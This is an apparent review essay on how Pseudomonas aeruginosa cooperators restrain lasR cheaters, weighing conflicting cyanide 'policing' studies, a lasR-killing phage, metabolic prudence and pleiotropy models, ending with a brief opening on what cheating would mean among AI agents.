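Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015), in *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, proposed that quorum sensing controls protease, cyanide and resistance to cyanide. If so, a cheater with a mutated lasR gene avoids the burden of making protease and cyanide but loses its protection against its neighbours' cyanide. In their experiments, lasR mutants overran cooperators that lacked either RhlR or a gene for making cyanide. They also found that cyanide harmed lasR mutants more than it harmed cooperators,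 and that making it slowed the cooperators' growth.

A simple calculation (the author's own) shows why the difference in resistance matters so much. Suppose a mutant grows faster by s because it makes no protease, and making cyanide slows a cooperator by k. The poison itself slows cooperators by d₁ and mutants by d₂. Mutants become rarer only if:

d₂ − d₁ > s + k

If s is 10%, k is 3% and d₁ is 5%, the cyanide must slow the mutants by more than 18%. If it slows both types equally, the mutants keep their full advantage, no matter how much cyanide the culture contains.

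The hypothesis also has trouble explaining why the mutants level off. They make almost no cyanide, so the total should fall as they spread. When their share rises from 1% to 20%, the cooperators' share falls from 99% to 80%, and each cooperator must make about 24% more cyanide to keep the total constant. Otherwise, cyanide should suppress mutants best when they are rare and fail as they become common, but in these experiments rare mutants spread and then stop spreading.

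Timing may support the hypothesis. *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Feng, Kostylev and colleagues, 2019) found that the mutants' advantage is greatest in the early and middle stages of rapid growth. The bacteria make most of their cyanide later, when the culture is dense. The mutants' share of the population could therefore rise early each day and fall partway back before the next transfer.

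### A direct test

Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, compared cooperators that made cyanide with otherwise identical ones that couldn't because they lacked the gene hcnB. They mixed each type with lasR mutants at a ratio of 99:1 and grew the mixtures on casein for 24 hours. If cyanide holds the mutants back, the mutants should have done better among cooperators that couldn't make it.

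They repeated the comparison with high and low aeration. Low oxygen increases cyanide production, and a closed tube keeps the gas from escaping. The low-aeration cultures accumulated a lot of cyanide, about 100 micromoles per litre (µM). The high-aeration cultures contained no detectable cyanide, although Wang and her colleagues had reported policing under similar conditions.

The lasR mutants outgrew the cooperators in every mixture. Their advantage was the same whether or not the cooperators made cyanide, at both levels of aeration. One day of growth might be too short to reveal a very small effect, so the researchers continued the low-aeration experiment for three days. They still found no sign that cyanide held the mutants back, although they had only three cultures of each mixture.

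Cyanide production might have harmed the mutants while slowing the cooperators by the same amount, which would have hidden the effect. To check this, Smith and colleagues grew cooperators that make cyanide and cooperators that don't in separate cultures. Both types grew equally well, so making cyanide did not measurably slow the cooperators' growth.

The researchers then added 100 µM of cyanide to separate cultures in a rich broth, where the bacteria don't need protease. The cyanide slowed the growth of the normal strain, the lasR mutant and a mutant without LasR or RhlR by the same amount, so d₁ and d₂ in the calculation above were equal. A strain without two sets of resistance genes grew far worse, which shows that the dose was high enough to reveal a lack of resistance.

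How the bacteria control their resistance genes explains this result. These genes are cioAB, which encodes the Cio oxidase, and a cluster of six genes. The researchers measured the genes' activity by attaching a reporter enzyme to their control regions. A low dose of cyanide strongly activated the cluster even in lasR mutants, while quorum sensing without cyanide did not. The cioAB genes were already fairly active in dense cultures of every strain, and cyanide changed their activity by at most a factor of two. The genes for making cyanide, by contrast, were about 100 times less active in lasR mutants. A mutant therefore stops making cyanide but can still protect itself from it.

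Smith and colleagues also argued that the original experiments could have produced their results without policing. Cooperators that lack RhlR make no cyanide, but they also make less protease, so a population of them should collapse at a lower share of cheaters. The cyanide-negative strain in the 2015 study grew much faster than its parent, while the one Smith and colleagues used did not. Some of the mixed cultures also had no normal strain for comparison. Cultures that last for weeks pick up new mutations, which may affect the outcome.

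### Evidence that cyanide holds cheaters back

Members of the original group had meanwhile found that they could also change cyanide production through the nitrogen supply. In *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters in Populations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018) grew the bacteria on casein with and without ammonium sulfate, a nitrogen source. The mutants levelled off at about 27% of the population when it was present, but without it they passed 60% and the populations collapsed.

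*P. aeruginosa* can convert glycine to cyanide or break it down to obtain ammonia. When the broth already contained ammonium, the genes for breaking down glycine were less active, the genes for making cyanide were about twice as active, and the cultures produced more cyanide. Ammonium also nearly doubled the activity of RhlR when 10% of the cells were lasR mutants. This could let cooperators maintain the cyanide supply as mutants spread.

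Ammonium might also help cooperators without cyanide. It gives the bacteria another source of nitrogen, so they depend less on digesting casein, and the burden of making protease may matter less. To test the role of cyanide, Yan and colleagues added fluid from mixed cultures to growing lasR mutants. Fluid from cultures with ammonium slowed the mutants' growth, but fluid from cultures without ammonium, or with cooperators that couldn't make cyanide, did not. This is good evidence that cyanide in the fluid can harm mutants, but the experiment didn't show whether it would have harmed cooperators just as much.

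Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) measured that difference in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*, published four months after Smith's paper. They grew the normal strain and a lasR mutant in rich broth with different amounts of cyanide, then counted the cells after 16 hours. The median lethal dose was about 470 µM for the normal strain and 60 µM for the mutant. At 100 µM, the dose that had slowed both types equally in the other laboratory, the normal strain survived 3.5 times as well as the mutant.

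The 2019 experiments also suggested that cells control resistance in a different way. With cyanide present, the gene cioA was eight times as active in the normal strain as in a mutant without LasR or RhlR. Yan and colleagues concluded that cells need both quorum sensing and a cue linked to cyanide to switch the gene on. The cue is probably reactive oxygen, damaging molecules that cells produce when cyanide interferes with their respiration.

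When mixed with cooperators that made cyanide but lacked Cio, lasR mutants rose from 1% to about 50% within three days, and the cultures stopped growing after the fifth day. Among normal cooperators, the mutants levelled off at 20%. Copper sulfate, which reduces the activity of cioA, also let the mutants spread until the population collapsed.

These results are weaker evidence for policing than they appear. Cooperators without Cio lack its protection against cyanide, so cyanide would put them at a disadvantage even if lasR mutants were exactly as resistant as normal cooperators. In the calculation above, removing Cio raises d₁ but doesn't show that d₂ was ever larger. The experiment does suggest that the cultures contained harmful amounts of cyanide. But the bacteria without Cio grew normally on their own in casein broth, which is hard to explain unless mixed cultures contain more cyanide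 or reactive oxygen than pure ones.

### Why the results conflict

The two 2019 studies differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Smith and colleagues | Yan and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered cooperators in the mixtures | Make no cyanide | Make cyanide but lack Cio |
| Length of the mixed cultures | One day, extended to three | Five days or more |
| Aeration | High and low | Shaken tubes only |
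| Cyanide added to separate cultures | 100 µM, with low aeration | Up to 500 µM, in shaken tubes |
| Cyanide added to measure resistance genes | 25 µM | 150 µM |
| Resistance of lasR mutants | Same as normal strain | Much lower than normal strain |

Aeration is the most promising explanation for the conflicting results of tests with added cyanide. The oxidases that resist cyanide differ in how well they work at low oxygen, so a lasR mutant might have enough protection in a closed tube but too little in a shaken one. Even if this is right, the policing hypothesis would still have a problem, because Smith and colleagues found no cyanide in well-aerated cultures of the kind where policing is supposed to happen. The 2018 study measured cyanide in tubes with rubber stoppers, which would trap the gas and limit oxygen, so its readings may be higher than the levels in ordinary cultures. But the 2019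 study also reported cyanide in casein broth, so modest differences in tubes and shaking may determine whether the gas accumulates.

The difference in experiment length explains less. To rise from 1% to 50% in three days, mutants must increase about 4.6-fold each day relative to the cooperators. If cyanide normally prevents such a rapid increase, removing it should have had a visible effect within the three days that Smith and colleagues watched. They might still have missed a weaker effect that accumulates over weeks, or one that appears only once mutants are common.

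The laboratories may also have used strains that differ in unknown ways. Smith's group deleted hcnB and Wang's deleted hcnC. The cell needs both genes to make cyanide, yet only the hcnC deletion made the bacteria grow faster. An unnoticed mutation elsewhere in the genome or different growing conditions could explain this.

An experiment could separate these explanations by growing both laboratories' strains side by side, at both levels of aeration, and measuring cyanide throughout. Researchers would also put the missing gene back into the cyanide-negative cooperators to check that the gene alone was responsible for any change. Neither Yan and colleagues' 2019 paper nor a 2025 paper from the original group cites the refutation.

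The controlled mixtures favour Smith and colleagues, because they removed cyanide and almost nothing else. But their result may apply only to their conditions. The large difference in lethal dose is hard to dismiss, and it suggests cyanide would matter wherever enough of the gas builds up and lasR mutants fail to switch on their defences.

### Mutations and pigments that could do the same job

Cooperators can compete with cheaters without harming them if they become better at using casein. Asfahl, Walsh and colleagues (2015), in *Non-social adaptation defers a tragedy of the commons in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that cooperators often do this by losing psdR, a gene that normally limits the uptake and processing of small pieces of protein. Biologists call the mutation non-social because it makes the cell grow faster on casein without changing how much protease it makes for others.

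A lasR mutant would benefit from losing psdR too, but cooperators are likely to lose it first because there are more of them. When 99% of cells are cooperators, a new mutation is 99 times as likely to occur in a cooperator as in a cheater. Suppose losing psdR speeds up growth by 20%, while cheating speeds it up by 10%. A cooperator without psdR then grows about 9% faster than a cheater that still has it (1.2/1.1), and the cheaters become rarer.

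Losing psdR protects cooperators only temporarily. Once most of them have lost it, a descendant that also loses lasR has the advantages of both mutations and can spread. Asfahl and colleagues describe the psdR mutation as only delaying collapse. In 2025, other researchers isolated three lasR mutants from a 25-day culture, and all three also carried psdR mutations.

This explanation fits part of Smith's experiment. After the first day, the share of lasR mutants stopped rising or fell in most of the six cultures, including some whose cooperators made no cyanide. It fits the results from Yan's group less well. Cooperators without Cio can lose psdR as easily as normal ones, so the mutation doesn't explain why only the normal ones kept the cheaters at 20%.

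Pyocyanin, a blue-green pigment that *P. aeruginosa* secretes, is another candidate. It can damage cells by reacting with oxygen to form reactive oxygen species. Castañeda-Tamez, Ramírez-Peris and colleagues reported in *Pyocyanin Restricts Social Cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2018) that the pigment impairs cheaters with defective quorum sensing. Cells without RhlR don't make pyocyanin, so Wang's group may have removed two poisons when they deleted the gene for RhlR.

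The pigment also complicates some of the evidence for cyanide. In 2019 Yan and colleagues found that lasR mutants were more sensitive than the normal strain to hydrogen peroxide, a form of reactive oxygen. When they added catalase, an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide, the mutants spread until the population collapsed. They attributed the peroxide to cyanide, but catalase would also destroy peroxide that came from pyocyanin. Oxidative damage probably holds the mutants back in these cultures, but the experiment doesn't show which compound causes it.

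Neither poison is necessary in every strain. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2024) examined E90, an isolate in which RhlR no longer depends on LasR, so the potential cheaters are cells without RhlR. These mutants lost to cooperators that couldn't make cyanide and to cooperators that couldn't make phenazines, the chemical family that includes pyocyanin. Each test removed only one type of poison, so the other could have made up for its loss. In a similar isolate, E80, mutants without RhlR are more sensitive to cyanide than their parent strain, which suggests that the importance of cyanide varies between strains.

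### A virus that kills lasR mutants

The clinical isolate CI27 has lost the genes for making cyanide, along with about 57,000 base pairs of surrounding DNA. If cooperators needed cyanide to control cheaters, cheating lasR mutants should take over its populations. Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, grew five populations of CI27 on casein with daily transfers. Protease-negative cells, most of them presumably lasR mutants, first appeared on day 20 or later and never reached 10% of the cells.

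CI27 carries the DNA of seven viruses in its chromosome. Such a virus can stay dormant and be copied whenever the cell divides. It can also become active, multiply and burst the cell, releasing particles that infect other cells. A dormant virus normally gives its host some immunity to the same virus.

Chen and colleagues grew a CI27 lasR mutant alone in a broth of already digested casein, where it doesn't need protease. For several days it grew as well as the normal strain. Between about the sixth and eighth days, many cells burst, and the number of living cells fell to about 20% of its earlier level. Of the seven viruses, the fluid then contained almost only RC3. Cultures of the normal strain remained stable for all ten days.

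The bursting depended on new infections from outside the cell. RC3 enters through the pili, hair-like structures on the cell surface, and lasR mutants without pili survived. Chen and colleagues concluded that losing LasR weakens a cell's immunity to RC3, although they don't yet know how. The effect doesn't depend on RhlR, because CI27 mutants that lacked only RhlR did not burst. When the researchers put RC3 into two common laboratory strains, PAO1 and PA14, their lasR mutants burst too. Three related viruses had no such effect in PAO1.

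To find out whether RC3 could protect cooperators, they used PAO1 bacteria without the genes for making cyanide. They started 11 cultures with the virus and 11 without it, each with about 90% cooperators and 10% lasR mutants, and transferred them daily on casein:

| | Without RC3 | With RC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped growing after the third transfer | 1 | 0 |
| Stopped growing after the fourth transfer | 7 | 0 |
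| Stopped growing after the fifth transfer | 3 | 0 |
| Still growing at the end | 0 | 11 |

The lasR mutants spread more slowly when the virus RC3 was present. This result is clear because the virus was the only planned difference between the two sets of cultures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the virus is especially dangerous to mutants when they first appear, because a few susceptible cells then face many virus particles.

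It is less certain that RC3 keeps cheaters rare in CI27 itself. Chen and colleagues added the virus to another strain, but they didn't remove it from CI27 to see whether cheaters would spread. By day 25, another virus had replaced RC3 as the most abundant in the CI27 cultures. Some cheaters may also escape RC3. One of the three lasR mutants sequenced had lost part of a gene needed to make pili, which could stop the virus from entering the cell.

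The 2025 study also leaves the cyanide dispute unresolved. As a control, Chen and colleagues grew PAO1 strains with and without hcnC on casein. In the normal strain, protease-negative cells appeared by day 20 and reached 20–40% of the population. In the four cyanide-negative populations, they appeared as early as day 10 and reached higher levels, and the cultures then stopped growing. This agrees with the 2015 result, but it comes from the same research group and the kind of experiment that Smith and colleagues criticised. The 11 cultures that collapsed without RC3 don't settle the dispute either, because that experiment included no cyanide-producing bacteria for comparison.

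### Is it policing?

A *Pseudomonas* cell releases cyanide without inspecting the cells around it, unlike a honeybee worker, which inspects an egg and eats it if it lacks the right signal. The gas spreads to cooperators, *lasR* mutants and other species alike, so any difference in harm depends on how resistant each cell is.

Cyanide probably didn't evolve as a defence against lasR mutants. It harms many kinds of organism, and Smith and colleagues think it evolved to help *P. aeruginosa* compete with other species or attack its hosts. Smalley, An and colleagues (2015) found in *Quorum Sensing Protects Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* that cyanide was the most effective of the bacterium's quorum-controlled weapons against another species, *Burkholderia multivorans*. These weapons also stopped *B. multivorans* from living off *P. aeruginosa*'s protease. Cyanide may therefore protect the public good from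 other species even if it does nothing to lasR mutants.

The bacteria's response to cheaters, if they have one, is also poorly suited to policing. In the 2018 experiments, cooperators made the least cyanide when they had no ammonium, which is when cheaters were most likely to cause a collapse. Yan and colleagues themselves noted that the mechanism doesn't require the bacteria to detect cheaters, and that the change in cyanide production most likely reflects the bacteria's metabolic needs. Cooperators were more sensitive to cheaters in the 2019 study, where they raised the activity of cioA almost 50-fold in cultures where policing was supposed to occur, but that gene protects the cooperator rather than punishing the mutant.

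Ågren and colleagues use a strict definition of enforcement, which requires that it evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour. There is little evidence that cyanide production did, so "policing" is a misleading name even if cyanide has the effect proposed in the 2015 hypothesis. The proposed mechanism is closer to a metabolic constraint, since a mutation that stops a cell from contributing also removes its private protection against cyanide. The virus RC3 is even further from policing. It spreads by killing cells that can't resist it, and cooperators benefit because those cells happen to include lasR mutants.

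The name also raises the question of second-order free riders. If making cyanide slows growth, as Wang and colleagues reported, a cell that keeps its protease and its resistance but stops making cyanide should outgrow the cells that still make it. Its neighbours would still supply the gas, so it would be as safe from lasR mutants as they are. Such cells would gradually replace the cyanide producers and leave the population unprotected. If making cyanide puts cells at no measurable disadvantage, as Smith and colleagues found, this problem largely disappears. The natural strain CI27 has lost the cyanide genes altogether, although nobody knows whether this is the reason.

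## How metabolism and gene regulation make cheating unprofitable

LasR controls much more than protease and cyanide. A *P. aeruginosa* cell that loses it also becomes worse at using certain foods, so a mutant that saves energy by making less protease may lose more than it saves. Some other forms of cooperation use so little of what a cell needs that a cheater saves almost nothing by not cooperating. Such constraints clearly hold cheaters back in some laboratory cultures, but biologists disagree about how long they last, because a further mutation might remove the constraint and leave the cheating intact.

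### A private benefit that depends on quorum sensing

*P. aeruginosa* can feed on adenosine, one of the building blocks of RNA. The enzyme Nuh splits adenosine into ribose and adenine. Nuh stays between the inner and outer membranes of the cell that makes it, so it is a private good. LasR switches on the gene for Nuh as well as the genes for protease, so a *lasR* mutant uses adenosine poorly.

In 2012, Dandekar and colleagues grew the bacteria on casein and adenosine together, with daily transfers to fresh broth. The lasR mutants stayed far rarer over 30 days than they do on casein alone. The researchers concluded that losing the private good puts a "metabolic constraint" on cheating.

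How large must the private benefit be to cancel the gain from cheating? dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, give the condition. A cell pays c to make a public good worth b in total, which N cells share equally, and a cell that stops cooperating also loses a private benefit d. With relatedness r, selection favours cooperation when:

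d > c − b/N − r(N − 1)b/N

In the ten-cell game, c is 1 and b is 3. A cell that switches to cheating among nine cooperators goes from 3 units to 3.7. If the same mutation removes a private benefit worth 0.8, the cell ends with 2.9 and would have done better to cooperate. The table gives the smallest private benefit that is enough, for groups of ten and for a group so large that a cell gets back almost nothing of what it contributes:

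| Relatedness (r) | Group of 10 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | None needed | 0.10 |

The private benefit never has to exceed c, the cost of making the public good. That makes the idea look promising, since a food source may well be worth more to a cell than the energy the cell spends on protease.

Feng and colleagues repeated the adenosine experiment in 2019 and followed the cultures for 60 hours. In broth with 1% casein, lasR mutants rose from 1% of the population to 24% in a day. They also spread in broth with 0.75% casein, but not when it also contained 0.75% adenosine, whether they started at 1% or 10% of the population. The effect of adenosine was clearest after growth had stopped, when the mutants died faster than the cooperators.

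The simple explanation, that adenosine speeds up the cooperators' growth, doesn't fit the numbers very well. To go from 1% to 24% in a day, the mutants must multiply about 31 times as much as the cooperators. But normal cells take 45 hours to double on adenosine alone, so they would increase by only about 45% in a day. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in a *Corrigendum* to an earlier article, attribute this slow growth to the lack of a gene that helps other bacteria process ribose. Cells that also have casein may use adenosine faster, because a dense culture switches on Nuh. Still, adenosine probably does more to keep the cooperators alive once the casein runs low than to speed up their growth.

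Critics had proposed another explanation for the 2012 result, that the bacteria might adapt to live on adenosine and largely ignore the casein. They would then not need protease, and lasR mutants would have nothing to exploit. Feng and colleagues tested this with a strain that had already adapted to adenosine. It carried ten copies of the DNA segment containing the gene for Nuh, and it doubled in 5 hours. When they deleted lasR from this strain, the mutant grew as well as its parent on adenosine alone. When they mixed the mutant with its parent, it spread on casein but stayed rare on casein with adenosine, and its share fell straight away on adenosine alone.

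This is good evidence against the critics, because a mutant that merely had nothing to exploit should have kept its share. It is also hard to reconcile with the private-benefit explanation. The adapted mutant could still use adenosine well, so it hadn't lost the benefit whose loss is supposed to hold mutants back, yet it lost to its parent whenever adenosine was present. Feng and colleagues say they don't understand why. The cooperators may release something that harms the mutants, as in the cyanide hypothesis, but the experiment didn't test for that.

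The constraint also doesn't stop lasI mutants, which don't make the main quorum-sensing signal but can still respond to it. *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats Is Influenced by the Diffusivity of the Environment* (2017) found that lasI mutants could cheat in a broth based on adenosine, while lasR mutants could not. Their neighbours' signal switches on the lasI mutants' Nuh and protease, so they cheat only by saving the energy of making the signal.

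The link between adenosine and quorum sensing may not have evolved to restrain cheaters. The review *Sharing the sandbox* (2015) points out that if Nuh benefits a cell at any density, it is hard to see why the cell would wait for a quorum before making it. The review suggests that in nature adenosine may be available mainly where cells are crowded. Quorum sensing would then be a cue that adenosine is nearby, and any restraint on cheaters would be a side effect.

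### Cooperating only with surplus carbon

Colonies of *P. aeruginosa* can spread quickly across a soft, wet surface, which biologists call swarming. To swarm, the cells secrete rhamnolipids, soap-like molecules that let the colony slide. Rhamnolipids are a public good because any cell in the colony can slide on them. Making them seems to take a lot of resources, since a colony can secrete a fifth of its own mass in rhamnolipids. A swarming colony can end up with about seven times as many cells as a colony of mutants that make none.

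Non-producers don't overrun *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* colonies that secrete rhamnolipids, although one would expect them to. *A molecular mechanism that stabilizes cooperative secretions in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Xavier, Kim and Foster, 2010) explains this by the timing of production. Rhamnolipids consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, but a cell also needs other nutrients, such as nitrogen, to grow. When one of those runs short, the cell has carbon it can't use for growth, and it makes rhamnolipids from that surplus. Xavier and colleagues call this metabolic prudence.

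Suppose a cell takes up 100 units of carbon but has only enough nitrogen to use 80 of them for growth. A prudent cooperator turns the other 20 into rhamnolipids. A cheater makes none, but it grows no more than the cooperator because it can't use the other 20 for growth either. If nitrogen is plentiful, a cell that makes rhamnolipids regardless still uses 20 units on them and grows with 80, while a cheater grows with all 100 and so grows 25% more.

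Xavier and colleagues used a mutant without rhlA, a gene that cells need to make rhamnolipids. The normal strain did not lose to this mutant in a mixed swarm. The researchers then engineered a strain that made rhamnolipids all the time. When they mixed that strain with a non-producer, the non-producer rapidly replaced it. Both producing strains secrete the same product, so the comparison shows that the timing of production protects the normal strain.

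A later paper, *Integration of Metabolic and Quorum Sensing Signals Governing the Decision to Cooperate* (2015), combined growth measurements with a mathematical model to explain how the cells control production. During steady growth, the genes' activity rose in proportion to cell density as quorum-sensing signals built up. Surplus carbon then triggered high production. The measurements came from shaken liquid, which lacks the differences in food and signal between the edge and centre of a real swarm.

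*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (2013) bypassed this control with a strain that makes rhamnolipids in response to arabinose, a sugar the experimenters add. Its colonies did best with 0.25% arabinose. With less, the cells made too little rhamnolipid to swarm well, and with more, the burden on them began to outweigh the benefit of spreading.

Metabolic prudence can protect only goods that cells can make from surplus nutrients. Protease is a protein, so it contains nitrogen as well as carbon. A cell growing on casein also needs protease before it can eat, so it can't wait until it has food to spare. This may be why lasR mutants spread so readily in casein broth, while rhlA mutants don't increase their share of a swarm.

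Prudence doesn't remove cheaters either, because a cheater that saves nothing by cheating also loses nothing. If a mutation destroys rhlA in a prudent colony, the mutant's descendants should roughly hold their share. They do badly only when they found colonies of their own, which can't swarm. Xavier and colleagues think prudence could have evolved to deal with cheaters or simply as a means of growing faster.

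### One gene for two traits

The adenosine experiment is a special case of an older idea about pleiotropy. When food runs out, cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a small tower. Some cells die to form the stalk, while the others become spores at the top and can disperse from there. A cell that always avoided the stalk would seem to have a great advantage.

Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, studied dimA, a gene that affects whether a cell becomes stalk or spore. A dimA mutant doesn't respond to the signal that turns cells into stalk, so it should be an excellent cheater. But when it develops alongside normal cells, it is largely absent from the spores too. The gene affects both stalk and spore formation, so a cell that loses it avoids becoming stalk but also loses the reproductive benefit of becoming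 a spore.

dos Santos and colleagues object that such a link protects cooperation only if evolution can't break it. Their payoff condition compares a cooperator with a mutant that has lost both traits. A mutant that keeps the private trait and drops only the public one gives up nothing. In the ten-cell game it gains 0.7 units whether the private benefit is worth 0.8 units or 80. A large private benefit therefore gives no protection at all once this mutant exists.

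A simulation of 100 patches tested the argument. Ten cells started each patch and multiplied for ten generations, then their descendants mixed and colonised new patches. Cells without the private trait could not reproduce, which made the effect of linking that trait to cooperation as strong as possible. As long as mutation couldn't separate the two traits, cooperators outcompeted non-cooperators at any level of relatedness. When mutation could separate them, cooperation survived only where Hamilton's rule already favoured it, just as in simulations with no link.

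Another weakness of an unbreakable link as a theory of cooperation is that it would preserve any trait, including harmful ones. Suppose a cell makes an antibiotic that damages all the cells nearby, including itself. If the cell can't stop making the antibiotic without losing something more valuable, selection will maintain the trait. Dos Santos and colleagues compare this to Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can enforce anything.

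Their simulations also suggested the reverse, that cooperation could favour pleiotropy. Where relatives already cooperate, new cheaters still appear by mutation and slow the growth of their own patch before they die out. A cell with linked traits needs two mutations to produce a working cheater, one to break the link and one to stop cooperating, so its patch produces fewer cheaters and sends out more descendants. But dos Santos and colleagues think the known links in bacteria most likely exist because cells need both traits in the same conditions and it is efficient to switch them on together.

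### Replies to the objection

Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, replied that a link may only need to be temporary. Some kinds of cooperation are beneficial only when many individuals take part. If a cooperator loses 1 unit by cooperating and gains 3 units multiplied by the share of its neighbours that cooperate, it comes out ahead once more than a third of them do. The first cooperators would lose out, but a linked private benefit worth more than 1 unit could let cooperation spread past that threshold. After that, individuals that broke the link and stopped cooperating would no longer gain an advantage. A temporary link isn't enough in the ten-cell game, where a cheater gains 0.7 units however many others cooperate.

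Bentley and colleagues (2022) gave a broader reply in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*. They argued that the groups in the 2018 simulations didn't live long enough for cheaters to do much damage, so groups with linked traits had little advantage. When they lengthened the groups' lives in that model, pleiotropy did increase cooperation.

They then built a model of their own, in which each group grows from one cell to about 200. Cells keep dying and dividing after that, and each division can produce a mutant. The strength of pleiotropy, φ, is the chance that a mutation which disables one of the two traits disables the other as well:

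| Strength of pleiotropy (φ) | When cheaters reach 25% of the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | About day 25 |
| 0.5 | About day 40 |
| 1 | Not within 50 days |

Groups in the model reproduce or die out depending on how well they function, and cheaters make them function less well. Pleiotropy spread through the population of groups even though mutation could break the links between traits, and it did so even when the links themselves were a burden. It made an important difference in groups that went through as few as 5,000 to 10,000 cell divisions. In some conditions, cooperation persisted with pleiotropy but nearly vanished without it.

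The two models' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, pleiotropy reduces the number of cheaters within a group, but it can't save cooperation when relatedness is close to zero. It also doesn't evolve in either model to link two private traits, where there is nothing to cheat on. Bentley and colleagues are more convincing about animals, whose bodies are made of closely related cells and go through enormous numbers of cell divisions. They regard cancer as the best evidence for the idea, because in many cells the changes that cause uncontrolled division also kill the cell or stop it from dividing. In *Dictyostelium*, average relatedness within a tower is 0.98, which is high enough that kin selection could explain the cooperation, though it also means that dimA could be protecting that cooperation from new mutants.

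Bentley's model is a poor match for a flask of *Pseudomonas*, because the flask holds a single group and no better-functioning flask replaces it if cheaters take over. In the flask, a link between a cooperative trait and a private one lasts only until a mutation breaks it and the resulting cheater spreads. In an experiment cited by dos Santos and colleagues, some *P. aeruginosa* cells changed how they controlled a cooperative trait, stopped producing it, kept the private trait and outcompeted the cooperators.

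### Rewired bacteria from patients

Evolution has also rearranged these controls outside the laboratory, in bacteria from people with cystic fibrosis. In many of these bacteria, LasR no longer works, but RhlR has become independent of it and switches on protease instead. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* tested whether this arrangement resists cheaters by growing each of four isolates, E56, E90, E113 and E125, on casein for 30 days, or about 160 generations. All four needed a working rhlR gene to grow on casein.

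Cells that made little or no protease appeared in three of the four isolates. They became common in E56 and E113, and the total growth of those cultures fell. When the researchers deleted rhlR from the three isolates and mixed the mutants with their parents, the mutants rose from 10% of the population to between 50% and 70% within three days.

No such cells appeared in five separate trials of E90, whose rhlR mutants lose even to cooperators that can't make cyanide or can't make phenazines. Pleiotropy may be the reason. RhlR controls about 20 genes in all the isolates of this kind but at least 33 more in E90, and some of those might provide a private benefit. An E90 mutant that couldn't make RhlR's signal but could still respond to it did as well as its parent, as with the lasI mutants on adenosine.

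But E90's rhlR mutant grew normally by itself on digested casein, so it can't have lost anything it needed to live on that food. It fell behind only in mixed cultures, between 10 and 24 hours after they started. The adenosine-adapted lasR mutant did the same, and in both cases harm from the cooperators would explain the result more easily than a missing private benefit. The researchers tested for a poison by adding fluid from an E90 culture to the mutant, and it had no effect. They note that the test could have missed a substance that evaporates, breaks down quickly or stays attached to the cell.

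These isolates support only part of the objection to pleiotropy. They show that the link between protease and LasR can change, since evolution has put protease under another regulator. But the objection predicts that such rewiring will produce cells that keep the private goods and stop making the public one. These cells still cooperate, because they make protease, the public good, even without LasR.

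### When is a lasR mutant a cheater?

E56, one of the patient isolates, has no working LasR but still makes the protease that its own rhlR mutants exploit. It is therefore risky to assume that a strain with a broken lasR gene is a cheater, as biologists often do.

Some mutations also damage LasR without destroying it. *An anticipatory mechanism enhances the cooperative behaviors of quorum sensing mutants in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Yuan, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines LasR228, a variant that differs from the normal protein by one amino acid. Cells with this variant had appeared in several earlier experiments on casein, where they made up 10% to 30% of the population. Otherwise normal cells with the variant produced very little protease. Deleting psdR as well restored protease production almost to the normal level.

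The PsdR protein limits how fast cells grow on casein. It also binds to the DNA in front of lasR and reduces how much LasR the cell makes. Cells without PsdR make more of the weak LasR228 protein, enough to start a feedback loop in which LasR increases production of the signal that activates it. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this by placing the variant gene behind DNA that PsdR can't bind, which restored some protease even in cells with a working psdR. A different variant, LasR73, stayed inactive with or without psdR.

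They then grew strains without psdR together on casein. LasR73 cells, which couldn't grow on casein alone, lived off the protease made by LasR228 cells and outcompeted them, so the LasR228 cells were the cooperators in that mixture. But the same LasR228 cells acted as cheaters when mixed with cells that had normal LasR, and outcompeted them.

Mutations in psdR usually spread through a culture on casein before lasR mutants appear, and a cell that has already lost psdR would still cooperate to some extent after a mutation like LasR228. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe the loss of psdR as an "anticipatory" control on cheating. The term implies foresight, but mutants without psdR spread because they feed better, and their effect on LasR228 is a by-product. Losing psdR also does nothing about mutations that destroy LasR completely, which are more dangerous.

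A lasR mutation alone therefore doesn't identify a cheater. Whether the mutant cheats depends on its other genes, its food and the cells around it. On casein with adenosine, for example, an ordinary lasR mutant still eats what its neighbours digest but gains nothing by it, so it isn't a cheater there.

A lasR mutant can also become common for reasons unrelated to cheating. In Feng and colleagues' casein cultures, the broth had become alkaline after 60 hours, and the share of mutants was rising again, to 27% in cultures that began with 1% and 56% in those that began with 10%. The mutants were no longer outgrowing the cooperators by then, but lasR mutants tolerate alkaline conditions better, so more of the cooperators were dying.

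## What selection and cheating mean among AI agents

A lasR mutant cheats only if it leaves more descendants by letting its neighbours make the protease. AI agents have no descendants in the ordinary sense, so what counts as cheating among them is less obvious. An agent that does poor work may just be faulty, like a rhizobium with a damaging mutation. It cheats in the biological sense only if contributing less leads to more copies of the agent, or of its behaviour.

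### Can AI systems evolve?

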